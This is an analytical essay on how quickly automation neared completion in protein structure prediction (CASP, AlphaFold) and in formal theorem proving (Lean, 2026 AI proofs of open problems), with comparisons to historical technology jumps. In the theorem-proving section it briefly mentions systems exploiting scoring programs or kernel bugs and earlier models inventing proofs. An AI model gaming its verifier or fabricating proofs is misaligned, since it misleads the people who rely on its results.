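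## Protein structure prediction: a late jump to experimental accuracy

Laboratories can measure the shape of a protein, so a predicted shape can be checked against a measurement, whereas people can disagree about how good a translation is. For the hardest proteins, predictions were mostly wrong until 2016, but by 2020 they were nearly as accurate as the measurements. Full automation here means that a program takes the chemical sequence of a single protein and, without human help, returns a structure about as accurate as a laboratory's.

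### The task and the blind test

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists often find this shape by X-ray crystallography, in which they work out where the atoms are from how a crystal of the protein scatters X-rays. Finding one structure can take months or years. Reading a protein's sequence of amino acids is far cheaper, and by 2020 public databases held about 180 million protein sequences but only about 170,000 structures.

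In a 1972 Nobel Prize speech, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that a protein's amino acid sequence alone should determine its shape. If so, a computer could in theory predict the shape from the sequence. But it can't try every possible shape, because a typical protein has about 10³⁰⁰ of them by Cyrus Levinthal's 1969 estimate.

Since 1994 the field has measured progress with CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a blind test held every two years. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not published. Teams usually get three weeks to submit predictions and automatic servers get 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures.

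The main score is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the prediction over the measured structure and calculate what percentage of the amino acids are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its amino acids within those distances scores 70.

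A score above 50 usually means that the chain follows roughly the right path. *AlphaFold* (2020), an announcement by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, cites CASP's co-founder John Moult for the informal rule that about 90 is comparable with experiment. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, explain that the threshold is below 100 because the measured structures also contain errors and packing proteins into a crystal can bend parts of them. In earlier rounds, scores for even the easiest targets had levelled off at about 90.

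### A long plateau and two jumps

Related proteins tend to fold alike, so if a laboratory had already measured the structure of a close relative, modellers could use it as a template. Predictions made this way were often good long before 2018. CASP's hardest class, free modelling, consists of proteins with no detectable relative of known structure.

| CASP rounds | Best team's median GDT, hardest class | Main new method |
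|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2012 | about 40 or lower | Assembling fragments of known structures |
| 2014 and 2016 | about 40 or lower | Inferring contacts from co-evolution |
| 2018 | 59 | Predicting distances with a neural network (AlphaFold) |
| 2020 | 87 | Predicting coordinates directly (AlphaFold 2) |

During the plateau, even extra laboratory data hardly helped. In 2014, CASP gave some teams chemical measurements showing which parts of a protein lie near each other. *Blind testing cross-linking/mass spectrometry* compared the results of 19 groups with and without these data. With the data, the average score of their first-choice predictions rose only from 36.4 to 38.1.

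Co-evolution provided similar information without additional experiments. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other useful, so the two positions tend to change together across related species. But two positions that don't touch can also change together if both touch a third. Around 2010, researchers developed statistical methods that separated direct contacts from these indirect correlations.

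CASP also tested contact predictions separately. On hard targets, the best group's precision rose from about 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. Contact prediction was improving quickly while the scores for finished structures were still flat.

DeepMind first entered in 2018. Its original AlphaFold used a type of neural network common in image recognition to turn co-evolution data into estimated distances between amino acids. A separate procedure then searched for a shape that fit those distances. The predicted structures usually had the right overall fold but were far from experimental accuracy.

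AlphaFold 2, an entirely redesigned system, scored a median of 92.4 on all targets in 2020 and 87.0 on the hardest class, where the next best predictions were 25 points lower. About two-thirds of the 96 targets scored above 90. The lead was so large that the organisers worried DeepMind had cheated. As an extra test, the assessor Andrei Lupas gave the team a membrane protein whose structure his own group had been trying to solve for nearly a decade, and AlphaFold 2's prediction allowed the group to solve it.

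### What AlphaFold 2 changed

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for relatives of the protein and lines up their sequences in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The earlier system had reduced such tables to fixed co-evolution statistics before passing them to the network. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a new network that works on the table itself. During training, the developers hid or changed some entries and had the network predict the originals, so it learned which patterns mattered.

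The network keeps a second table with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. It revises both tables in 48 successive blocks, each of which also passes information between the tables. Many of the revisions use attention, an operation that learns how much weight to give each item when updating another. In the pair table, these revisions involve three amino acids at a time, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. No three-dimensional shape can have distances that break this rule.

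The next part of the network outputs coordinates. It treats every amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts with all of them at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place. While doing so, it can break the links between neighbours in the chain, which lets it correct one part of the structure without moving the rest. Because the whole network produces the final positions, training can adjust every part of it to reduce the error in those positions. The 2018 network was trained only to predict distances accurately. The new network also feeds its result back through itself several times, refining the structure on each pass.

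The developers then improved accuracy considerably by using the system's own predictions as training data. A first version predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, and the team kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores. They trained a new network from scratch, drawing three-quarters of the examples from these predictions and one-quarter from measured structures. They made the examples harder by cropping the proteins and removing some of the related sequences, so the new network could not simply reproduce the old answers.

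### Old data and a new method

Most of the data had been accumulating for decades. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures, dates from 1971, and cheap DNA sequencing had filled the sequence databases. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) describes AlphaFold as building on decades of laboratory work and gradually developed statistical methods. Attention-based networks were much newer. Google researchers had introduced the best-known design, for translation, in 2017.

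More data can cause a sudden improvement if a method needs a minimum amount. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when a protein had fewer than about 30 related sequences, but that more than 100 added little. Removing either of two large collections of sequences lowered the average score by less than one point, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points. Most proteins' scores barely changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. A steadily growing database can therefore make a particular protein predictable quite abruptly.

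The hard proteins were also hard for a shared reason: without a template, older methods could not work out distances accurately enough or combine them into a consistent shape. A network that could do both improved predictions for nearly all of these proteins at once, much like the shared component in the ten-task example. Driving is different, because fixing a car's response to a flooded road does little to improve its response to a police officer's hand signals.

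Users could also tolerate failures. If about a third of targets score below 90, the system has half a nine of reliability at that standard, although some of the shortfall comes from measurement errors. AlphaFold 2 estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is, so a biologist can rely on the parts with high estimated accuracy and do an experiment for the rest.

### Whether the end really went faster

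The jump also appears on other scales. Each GDT cut-off is half the next, so halving every error adds about 25 points if the errors lie between 1 and 8 ångströms. The rise from about 40 to 59 therefore corresponds to cutting errors by about 40%, and the rise from 59 to 87 to cutting them by a little more than half. The previous ten years had brought no comparable improvement. The second gain is also larger in log-odds, at about 1.5 compared with 0.8 for the first.

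DeepMind, a rich company, added to the effort going into the problem, but by a rough estimate it added too little to explain why the curve steepened. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors. If they had all worked on nothing else for the four years that DeepMind spent on AlphaFold, they would have put in 136 person-years. CASP attracted 97 groups in 2020, and if each had two full-time researchers, the field was putting in 194 person-years every year. DeepMind's engineers may have been unusually productive, but the final stretch still took little labour compared with what came before.

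Other groups also caught up quickly once they knew the method. By 2020 they had passed the level AlphaFold reached in 2018. David Baker's group at the University of Washington heard DeepMind outline AlphaFold 2's design at the CASP conference, and in July 2021 it published RoseTTAFold, which approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy. This suggests that the field had mainly lacked ideas, though money probably helped DeepMind find them sooner.

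Computing power is a weaker explanation. DeepMind trained the system for about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips. It compared this to running 100 to 200 graphics processors for a few weeks, and called it modest by the standards of large AI models at the time. The figure leaves out the experiments before the final run, and chips from ten years earlier would have been much slower. But many organisations could have afforded a run of this size in 2020, and only DeepMind had a system that accurate.

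The ceiling on the score can't explain the jump, but it can hide how much predictions improved afterwards. Scores for single proteins rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, attribute these small gains to uncertainty in the experiments. For one target in 2020, the best predictions fitted the raw laboratory data better than the published structure did. CASP scores will not show whether improvement beyond this point is slow and difficult.

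Coverage also rose very fast. Decades of laboratory work had produced measured structures covering 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, and AlphaFold 2 made confident predictions for 58% (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*). Many of the rest are in stretches that have no fixed shape. By July 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for nearly all catalogued proteins, since a typical prediction takes only minutes of computing. A newer open-source program, ESMFold2, has produced an even larger collection of predictions (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*).

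For single proteins, the last part of the work went faster than the middle. The best explanation is that the middle was hard because nobody knew how to combine the available data, and the method that solved this problem worked for most of the remaining proteins.

### What was still hard afterwards

Proteins usually work by binding to each other, to DNA and RNA, or to small molecules such as drugs, and many change shape when they bind. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released AlphaFold 3 in 2024 to predict the structures of these complexes. CASP16, held the same year, tested it along with about 200 other methods.

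| Problem | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | No overall fold missed; most lower scores came from large proteins |
| Protein complexes | Average contact score of about 0.8 out of 1 |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | Best group succeeded on just over 60% |
| RNA | Poor unless a related structure was known |
| Molecules with several shapes | A newly found shape predicted accurately for one target in ten |
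| Position of a drug-like molecule | AlphaFold 3 adequate in about half of cases |
| Strength of a drug-like molecule's binding | Weak, and no better with the measured structure supplied |

Structure prediction for single proteins met the strictest standard of automation. The best individual entrant was an automatic server, although teams with human experts had done better for much of CASP's history. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* describes fold prediction as nearly solved for single domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins.

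Accuracy on protein complexes also jumped in 2022, when teams adapted AlphaFold's methods to them. By 2024 progress had slowed, and some of the small gain that year may have come from easier targets. Antibodies remain difficult because the methods infer contacts between proteins from evidence in their sequences that they evolved together. An antibody and the virus protein it attaches to have no long shared history, so their sequences contain little of this evidence. The group that did best on antibodies started from physics-based docking, an older technique that tries out ways of fitting two molecules together.

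Choosing among predictions is also difficult. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* identifies this as a major bottleneck, because a team may generate a good structure without recognising it as the best. A laboratory measurement would show which structure is best, but predictions are meant to make that measurement unnecessary.

The best neural networks did no better on RNA than traditional methods. RNA probably lags because there is much less data to learn from. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 structures consisting solely of RNA in 2024. Data on drug-like molecules may grow faster, since the British OpenBind project aims to measure 500,000 of them bound to proteins within five years.

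Another limitation is that AlphaFold 2 may predict a normal shape for a protein that a mutation has stopped from folding. Changing one amino acid can have this effect on a protein while hardly altering the table of related sequences that the system uses. The system also learned to produce structures like those in the Protein Data Bank, which contains proteins that laboratories could measure. *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) lists the effects of mutations among the problems that remain even for single proteins.

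The 2026 round concentrated on such failures. CASP told laboratories that a protein AlphaFold 3 could predict well was probably too easy to submit, so average scores could fall even as the methods improve. The results came out at a conference in Rome that began on 30 November. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes several first places for a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin, including in single proteins and antibody complexes. The team ran several prediction programs and selected among their outputs. These rankings don't show how close the winning predictions came to experimental accuracy.

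General-purpose AI is still well behind the specialised programs. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on targets from the 2024 round and barred them from using other neural networks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 GDT with access to sequence and structure databases and 24.1 without it. On targets with no template, the agents' average was less than half of AlphaFold 3's. These scores may overstate the agents' ability, because the structures could have been in their training data. *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (Ouyang) argues that such models predict structures mostly by remembering proteins.

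### How much of drug development it covers

A predicted structure can help chemists design a molecule that fits a protein, but they also need to know how strongly the molecule will bind. In the 2024 round, the best ranking of molecules by binding strength had a correlation of 0.42 with the measured order. Ignoring ties, it put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The rankings did not improve when the organisers supplied the measured structures, so better structure prediction alone would not have helped.

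Even the position of a molecule is harder to predict than the average suggests. CASP's test cases came from drug companies that were refining molecules for well-known proteins, and the Protein Data Bank already included similar molecules for some of these proteins. Accuracy falls sharply for new kinds of complex, where a prediction would be most useful.

Most of the time and money in drug development goes to work other than determining protein structures. Developing a drug usually takes more than ten years, and about nine in ten candidates that enter human trials never reach the market, often because they don't help patients enough or are unsafe. A protein's structure doesn't show whether blocking the protein will treat a disease, or what else the drug will do in the body. AlphaFold 2 can save months or years of laboratory work on a structure, but the trials that follow take as long as before.

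## Theorem proving: fast progress where answers can be checked

A computer can check a mathematical proof by itself, whereas checking a predicted protein structure takes a laboratory. In early 2022 the best AI provers were solving problems from school competitions. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Full automation here means that a system produces a correct proof for a precisely stated problem without human guidance.

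### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs in formulas and prose, and they trust a proof once other experts have read it. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written as code. In Lean, the proof assistant used in many recent AI results, an author states the theorem formally and then supplies the steps. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from what came before. Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems, so they don't have to start from the basics of arithmetic.

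Lean is therefore a verifier, a procedure that reliably shows, with little effort, whether an answer is right. It checks a proof the same way whether it was written by a professor or by a program that is wrong 99% of the time.

Automated theorem proving needs a way to choose promising moves as well as a verifier. Ju and Dong (2026) explain that the symbolic programs of the mid-20th century automated formal logic but could not cope with the number of possible proofs. If a program has 30 possible moves at each step, there are about 590 trillion ten-step sequences. If it can narrow each choice to the three most promising moves, only 59,049 remain. Neural networks made it possible to guess promising moves, and the proof assistant could reject the bad guesses.

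### Why one success is enough

Suppose each attempt at a proof succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1% and *k* at 500, it is about 99%. A verifier rejects the 495 or so failures, so the user sees only a correct proof. Without a verifier, somebody would have to read all 500 attempts to find the five or so correct ones.

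In driving, by contrast, every trip has to go well. A car with a 99% chance of completing each trip safely would have a 0.7% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of completing 500 in a row. This is the same as the prover's chance of failing.

If a prover finds a proof with probability *p* on each attempt, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average. Raising its success rate on some kind of problem from 0.01% to 1% therefore cuts the average from 10,000 attempts to 100, even though the rate has risen by less than one percentage point. This is one way slow progress in a model can lead to a sudden rise in the number of problems it solves.

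But under this formula, repeated attempts help only if each has some chance of success. If a model lacks an idea that the proof requires, *p* may be so close to zero that no practical number of attempts will help.

### Training on proofs that pass

A verifier also produces training data, through a process researchers call expert iteration. Developers first translate a large collection of problems into formal statements. The system searches for proofs, the kernel rejects the ones that fail, and the developers retrain the network on the proofs that pass. The retrained network can solve some problems it couldn't solve before, and their proofs become training data for the next round.

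In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) described GPT-f, an early version of the approach built for Metamath, an older proof language. They repeatedly trained a second function to estimate how promising a half-finished proof was, so the search could focus on the best ones. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) presented a prover for Lean that solved problems from American school competitions and two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its developers found that the loop worked best when they added practice problems of widely varying difficulty.

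DeepMind used a much larger loop for AlphaProof, its 2024 system. A language model turned about a million problems into tens of millions of formal statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still practise on the resulting statements.

A translation system trained on automatic quality scores can learn to exploit the scoring program, but a prover can exploit Lean only if it finds a bug in the kernel. Training a prover with Lean can still fail in several other ways.

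If successes are too rare, a system has nothing to learn from. If it makes 1,000 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, and each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, the developers will get about one new proof. They need easier problems for the system to learn from first, and for research mathematics somebody has to find or invent them.

Long proofs make this worse. Suppose a prover picks a workable next step 90% of the time, and one bad step ruins the attempt. It will find a 44-step proof about once in 100 attempts but an 88-step proof only about once in 10,000. If it can prove a suitable halfway result first, it needs about 100 attempts for each half, or 200 in total. The hard part is then choosing the halfway result. *FIMO* (2023) describes a method called Draft, Sketch, and Prove, which takes intermediate results from a proof in ordinary language and uses an automated prover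 to fill the gaps.

Wrong formal statements matter most when the system is trying to settle a real question. In Lean, dividing a number by zero gives zero, and subtracting 3 from 2 also gives zero if both are natural numbers. A careless translation can therefore turn a hard conjecture into something trivially true, and Lean's kernel will accept a proof of it.

### From school problems to research problems

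Researchers have tracked formal provers mainly on two sets of problems. The miniF2F test set has 244 school-level problems, mostly from competitions. PutnamBench takes its problems from the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. When PutnamBench appeared in mid-2024, provers could solve a handful of its 640 problems.

| Date | Test | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Theorems from Metamath's library | 56% (GPT-f) |
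| 2021 | miniF2F | about 29% |
| February 2022 | miniF2F | 41% (OpenAI's Lean prover) |
| July 2024 | Mathematical Olympiad | Silver, 28 of 42 points (DeepMind) |
| April 2025 | miniF2F | 89% (DeepSeek) |
| April 2025 | PutnamBench | 7% (DeepSeek) |
| July 2025 | miniF2F | 99.6% (ByteDance) |
| July 2025 | PutnamBench | about 50% (ByteDance) |
| July 2025 | Mathematical Olympiad | Gold, 35 of 42 points (OpenAI and DeepMind) |
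| December 2025 | PutnamBench | 88% (ByteDance) |

Between April and July 2025, the number of unsolved miniF2F test problems fell from 27 to one. In log-odds, that is a gain of 3.4 in three months, compared with 2.4 in the previous three years. The April and July results came from different companies using different amounts of computing power, so the comparison is rough, but progress showed no sign of slowing near completion.

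The Olympiad medals came from different methods. For the silver, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and DeepMind's systems took up to three days on some of them. A year later, general language models wrote their proofs in English within the contest's time limit, and people graded them. One of these models, from OpenAI, gave no answer to the sixth and hardest problem. Its developers told Scientific American that this was progress because earlier models would have made up a proof.

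Informed people had thought gold unlikely. In *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*, a discussion of the 2022 prover, the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of gold by the end of 2025 below 8%.

The same happened on harder tests. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), AI had solved every problem at least once by 12 September 2026.

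### The open problems of 2026

AI then began to solve problems that nobody had solved. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (May 2026) summarised a DeepMind paper about an agent that proposes proofs and checks them in Lean. The agent had solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The table lists some of the best-known results of the year.

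| Problem | Result | Who and when | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (1946) | Points in a plane can have more pairs exactly one unit apart than Erdős thought | OpenAI model, 20 May | Nine outside mathematicians verified it |
| Unique Games Conjecture (2002) | For many optimisation problems, slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as the hardest puzzles with easily checked answers | OpenAI model, released 6 October | Lean |
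| Local smoothing conjecture (1991) | A limit on how sharply waves can focus | OpenAI models, found 18 October and published 26 October | Lean, a day after the discovery |
| Riemann hypothesis (1859) | The tightest possible control on how far the count of primes strays from its expected value | Levent Alpöge with Claude, 20 November | Lean, with several independent checkers |
| Invariant subspace problem | Some operators on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space leave no nontrivial closed subspace in place | Anthropic model, posted 2 December | Anthropic's researchers and proof checkers |

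This list is far from complete. By early October, OpenAI's model had also settled the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* calls this only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP≠VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation.

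The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much a verifier can save. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain the argument. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean:

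- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported on the day of the release that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled. One independently written kernel checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, so checkers could automatically compare the proof against it. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

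On the day that Alpöge released the proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, Torres reports, several readers using AI models had found problems in it. Lean users checked the correctness of 17 million lines faster than a specialist could check 940 pages.

A Lean check applies only to the proof in Lean. Torres also summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. Even if the Lean proof is correct, the written proof may not be.

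### Fast at the end, or fast on a chosen subset

Famous successes are weak evidence of how often AI fails. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom explain that companies announce their successes but usually not the failures, the costs or the amount of human help. Some solutions may also have already been in the literature. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI's models first found answers to ten supposedly open problems, most of the answers came from deep literature searches.

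Adamczewski and Bloom therefore chose 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, favouring interesting and difficult ones, and gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. The models had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean with no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. With so few successes, Astra's true success rate on problems like these could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. Requiring Lean may have lowered the score, since a model could find the argument but run out of money while formalising it.

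OpenAI said in its release of 6 October that it had given an internal model about 4,000 open problems. It published results on 372 of them, or 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted only 63% of these results as full solutions, while another 27% solved special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the 4,000 problems. At the time of their review, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

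OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt used as much computing, a full solution cost 17 times that with failures included, or about $1,700 to $17,000, which is still cheap for a problem that people have worked on for decades.

According to Leech and colleagues, the October results include apparent proofs of 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. That is 18%, compared with 6% overall, so AI doesn't seem to be solving only easy problems that experts had neglected. One model also solved problems in number theory, geometry and computer science within a few months, which fits the idea that a shared component makes many tasks easier at once.

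AI comes much closer to solving every problem when the solutions are short. First Proof (2026) tested five systems in October on ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved in 12 pages or less. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for a total of $36, and a more elaborate system that used Astra many times solved nine for $1,888. Cost therefore rose steeply near completion, from about $5 each for the first seven solutions to over $900 each for two more, though $900 is still little compared with the cost of a mathematician's time. An open-weight system, built on a model that anyone can download, solved none.

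Partial progress was also a poor guide to when a problem would be solved. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts the location of certain points, called zeros, and Claude did raise the share proven to lie there from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than the week before, but a proof arrived just over three months later.

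The article's reasoning was sound, because 67.2% did not measure how much of the work was done. Even a proof covering 100% of the zeros in the statistical sense could leave infinitely many exceptions. In October, OpenAI's model took another approach and ruled out zeros in a quarter of the region where they might have been. Aaronson recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) that somebody at a dinner the night before the full proof appeared asked him whether it was still several years away.

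Whether theorem proving has sped up near completion therefore depends on which list of problems we look at. AI finished the competition problems quickly and is close to finishing research problems with short known solutions. It has solved a small share of open problems very quickly, including some of the hardest, but most of those on the fixed lists remain unsolved. Open problems as a whole also have no natural point of completion, because mathematicians keep adding new ones. Part of the speed came from more spending, since companies put far more computing power into mathematics in 2026 than in 2020.

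### What mathematicians still do

OpenAI says the October results came from testing a model on a list of existing problems. Torres cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that most needed only one prompt, so those meet this section's standard of full automation. The Riemann proof doesn't, because Alpöge guided Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says he moved the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

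People also posed every problem in the table of results. Lean can confirm that a statement is true, but not whether it was worth proving. AI companies have so far relied on mathematicians to choose the problems, often decades in advance.

It is less clear whether people are still needed to build new theories. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (July 2026) stated that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques. The October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture weakens that claim. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). But a new construction for one proof is a smaller advance than a theory that organises a whole field, and the Riemann proof drew on most of the number theory people had developed over the past 50 years.

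People can still improve on AI results. Human mathematicians substantially strengthened the unit distance disproof within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

Explaining proofs may be the largest job left. Someone who read 50 pages a day, 250 days a year, would need 20 years to finish the written version of the Riemann proof. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract its main ideas. The Unique Games paper is shorter, but Moshkovitz called it impossible to read without AI help and had to ask GPT-6 Astra to assemble one of its central claims from pieces scattered across the text.

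First Proof's reviewers found similar faults in easier material. They judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. Seven of the more elaborate system's solutions did, but a third of its answers still received negative average scores. No program can check an explanation the way Lean checks a proof, so developers have no comparable way to generate thousands of good explanations for training.

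These explanations matter because mathematicians reuse ideas. Aaronson expects that once mathematicians understand the methods in the October papers, they will find many new uses for them, some practical. He adds that people could also let AI do the understanding and applying.

Mathematicians already use AI in their work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, although only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, expects large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work (Willison 2026, *1st August 2026*). He said this in June, before AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem or proved the Riemann hypothesis.

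## What other automation histories add to the four cases

People cite self-driving cars to show that the last part of automation is slow, and AlphaFold to show that it can be fast. Such cases are famous partly because of how they turned out. The four cases can show that both patterns occur and help explain them, but they can't show how common either is. Broader surveys and less famous histories help a little with that.

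### Sudden jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, investigated how often a technology leaps ahead of its past trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each leap in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, so it counts as a jump of 95 years.

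A study of 38 trends, including the size of ships, the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic, found that 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had one equal to a century or more. Some of these trends were too short or irregular to predict what should have come next, but in 12 of the 38 (32%), a jump of at least a century clearly broke with what came before. On average, such jumps made up 14% of a trend's total progress.

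Ten events produced all of these clear, large jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each one, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the atomic bomb and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they could not affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. The surge in completed 20-step jobs has a similar cause.

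The 32% is probably too high for technologies in general. AI Impacts (2019) collected about 90 suggestions of abrupt change, some from Facebook and Quora and some from Google searches for steep graphs. The researchers had no formal procedure for choosing among them, and they warn that the sample is probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. If closer study confirmed only a third of those, as the post supposes, the share would be 8%.

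Neither count shows how often the last part of a job goes quickly. Most of AI Impacts' trends, such as the height of the tallest building, have no end point. The method also doesn't count a surge that only makes up for lost time, so it would find no jump in the ten-task example, where the team that builds the component never gets ahead of its original pace.

The study included only two AI trends and found no jump of ten years in either. Chess programs improved so smoothly that Grace calls a 2008 program four years ahead of the trend "eye-catching". AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a trend that covered just two years.

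### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts also estimated when AI matched human beginners at various skills and when it matched the best humans.

| Skill | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional only) | about 21 |
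| Recognising photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Many of these dates are rough. The starting date in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) comes from a graph whose author gave no sources. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relied partly on informed guesses about early programs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* uses the year the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, notes that a program's win over one strong professional did not show that it was better than every human player.

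Chess has the best data on how fast programs improved along the way. Players have Elo ratings, which behave like log-odds, so a 400-point lead means that the stronger player should score about ten times as many points in their games as the weaker one. The best program's rating rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or 43 points a year. It then reached 3558 by July 2020, or 47 points a year. Computers and people mostly earn their ratings in separate events, so the comparison is approximate, but nothing suggests that progress slowed as programs approached the world champion's level. Chess took 49 years because the gap between a beginner and a champion is very wide.

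Image recognition seems to show the opposite pattern, although the two human standards used in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) were close together. Researchers needed more than 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one. The untrained standard was a 19% error rate, the median for five volunteers who could make five guesses per picture. The trained standard was the 5.1% error rate of the better of two trained annotators, less than two halvings below the untrained standard.

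A narrow gap can also take a long time to close. Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* found that software started just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it. Other systems may still lag behind the best one. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a test of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from US veterans. The algorithms caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

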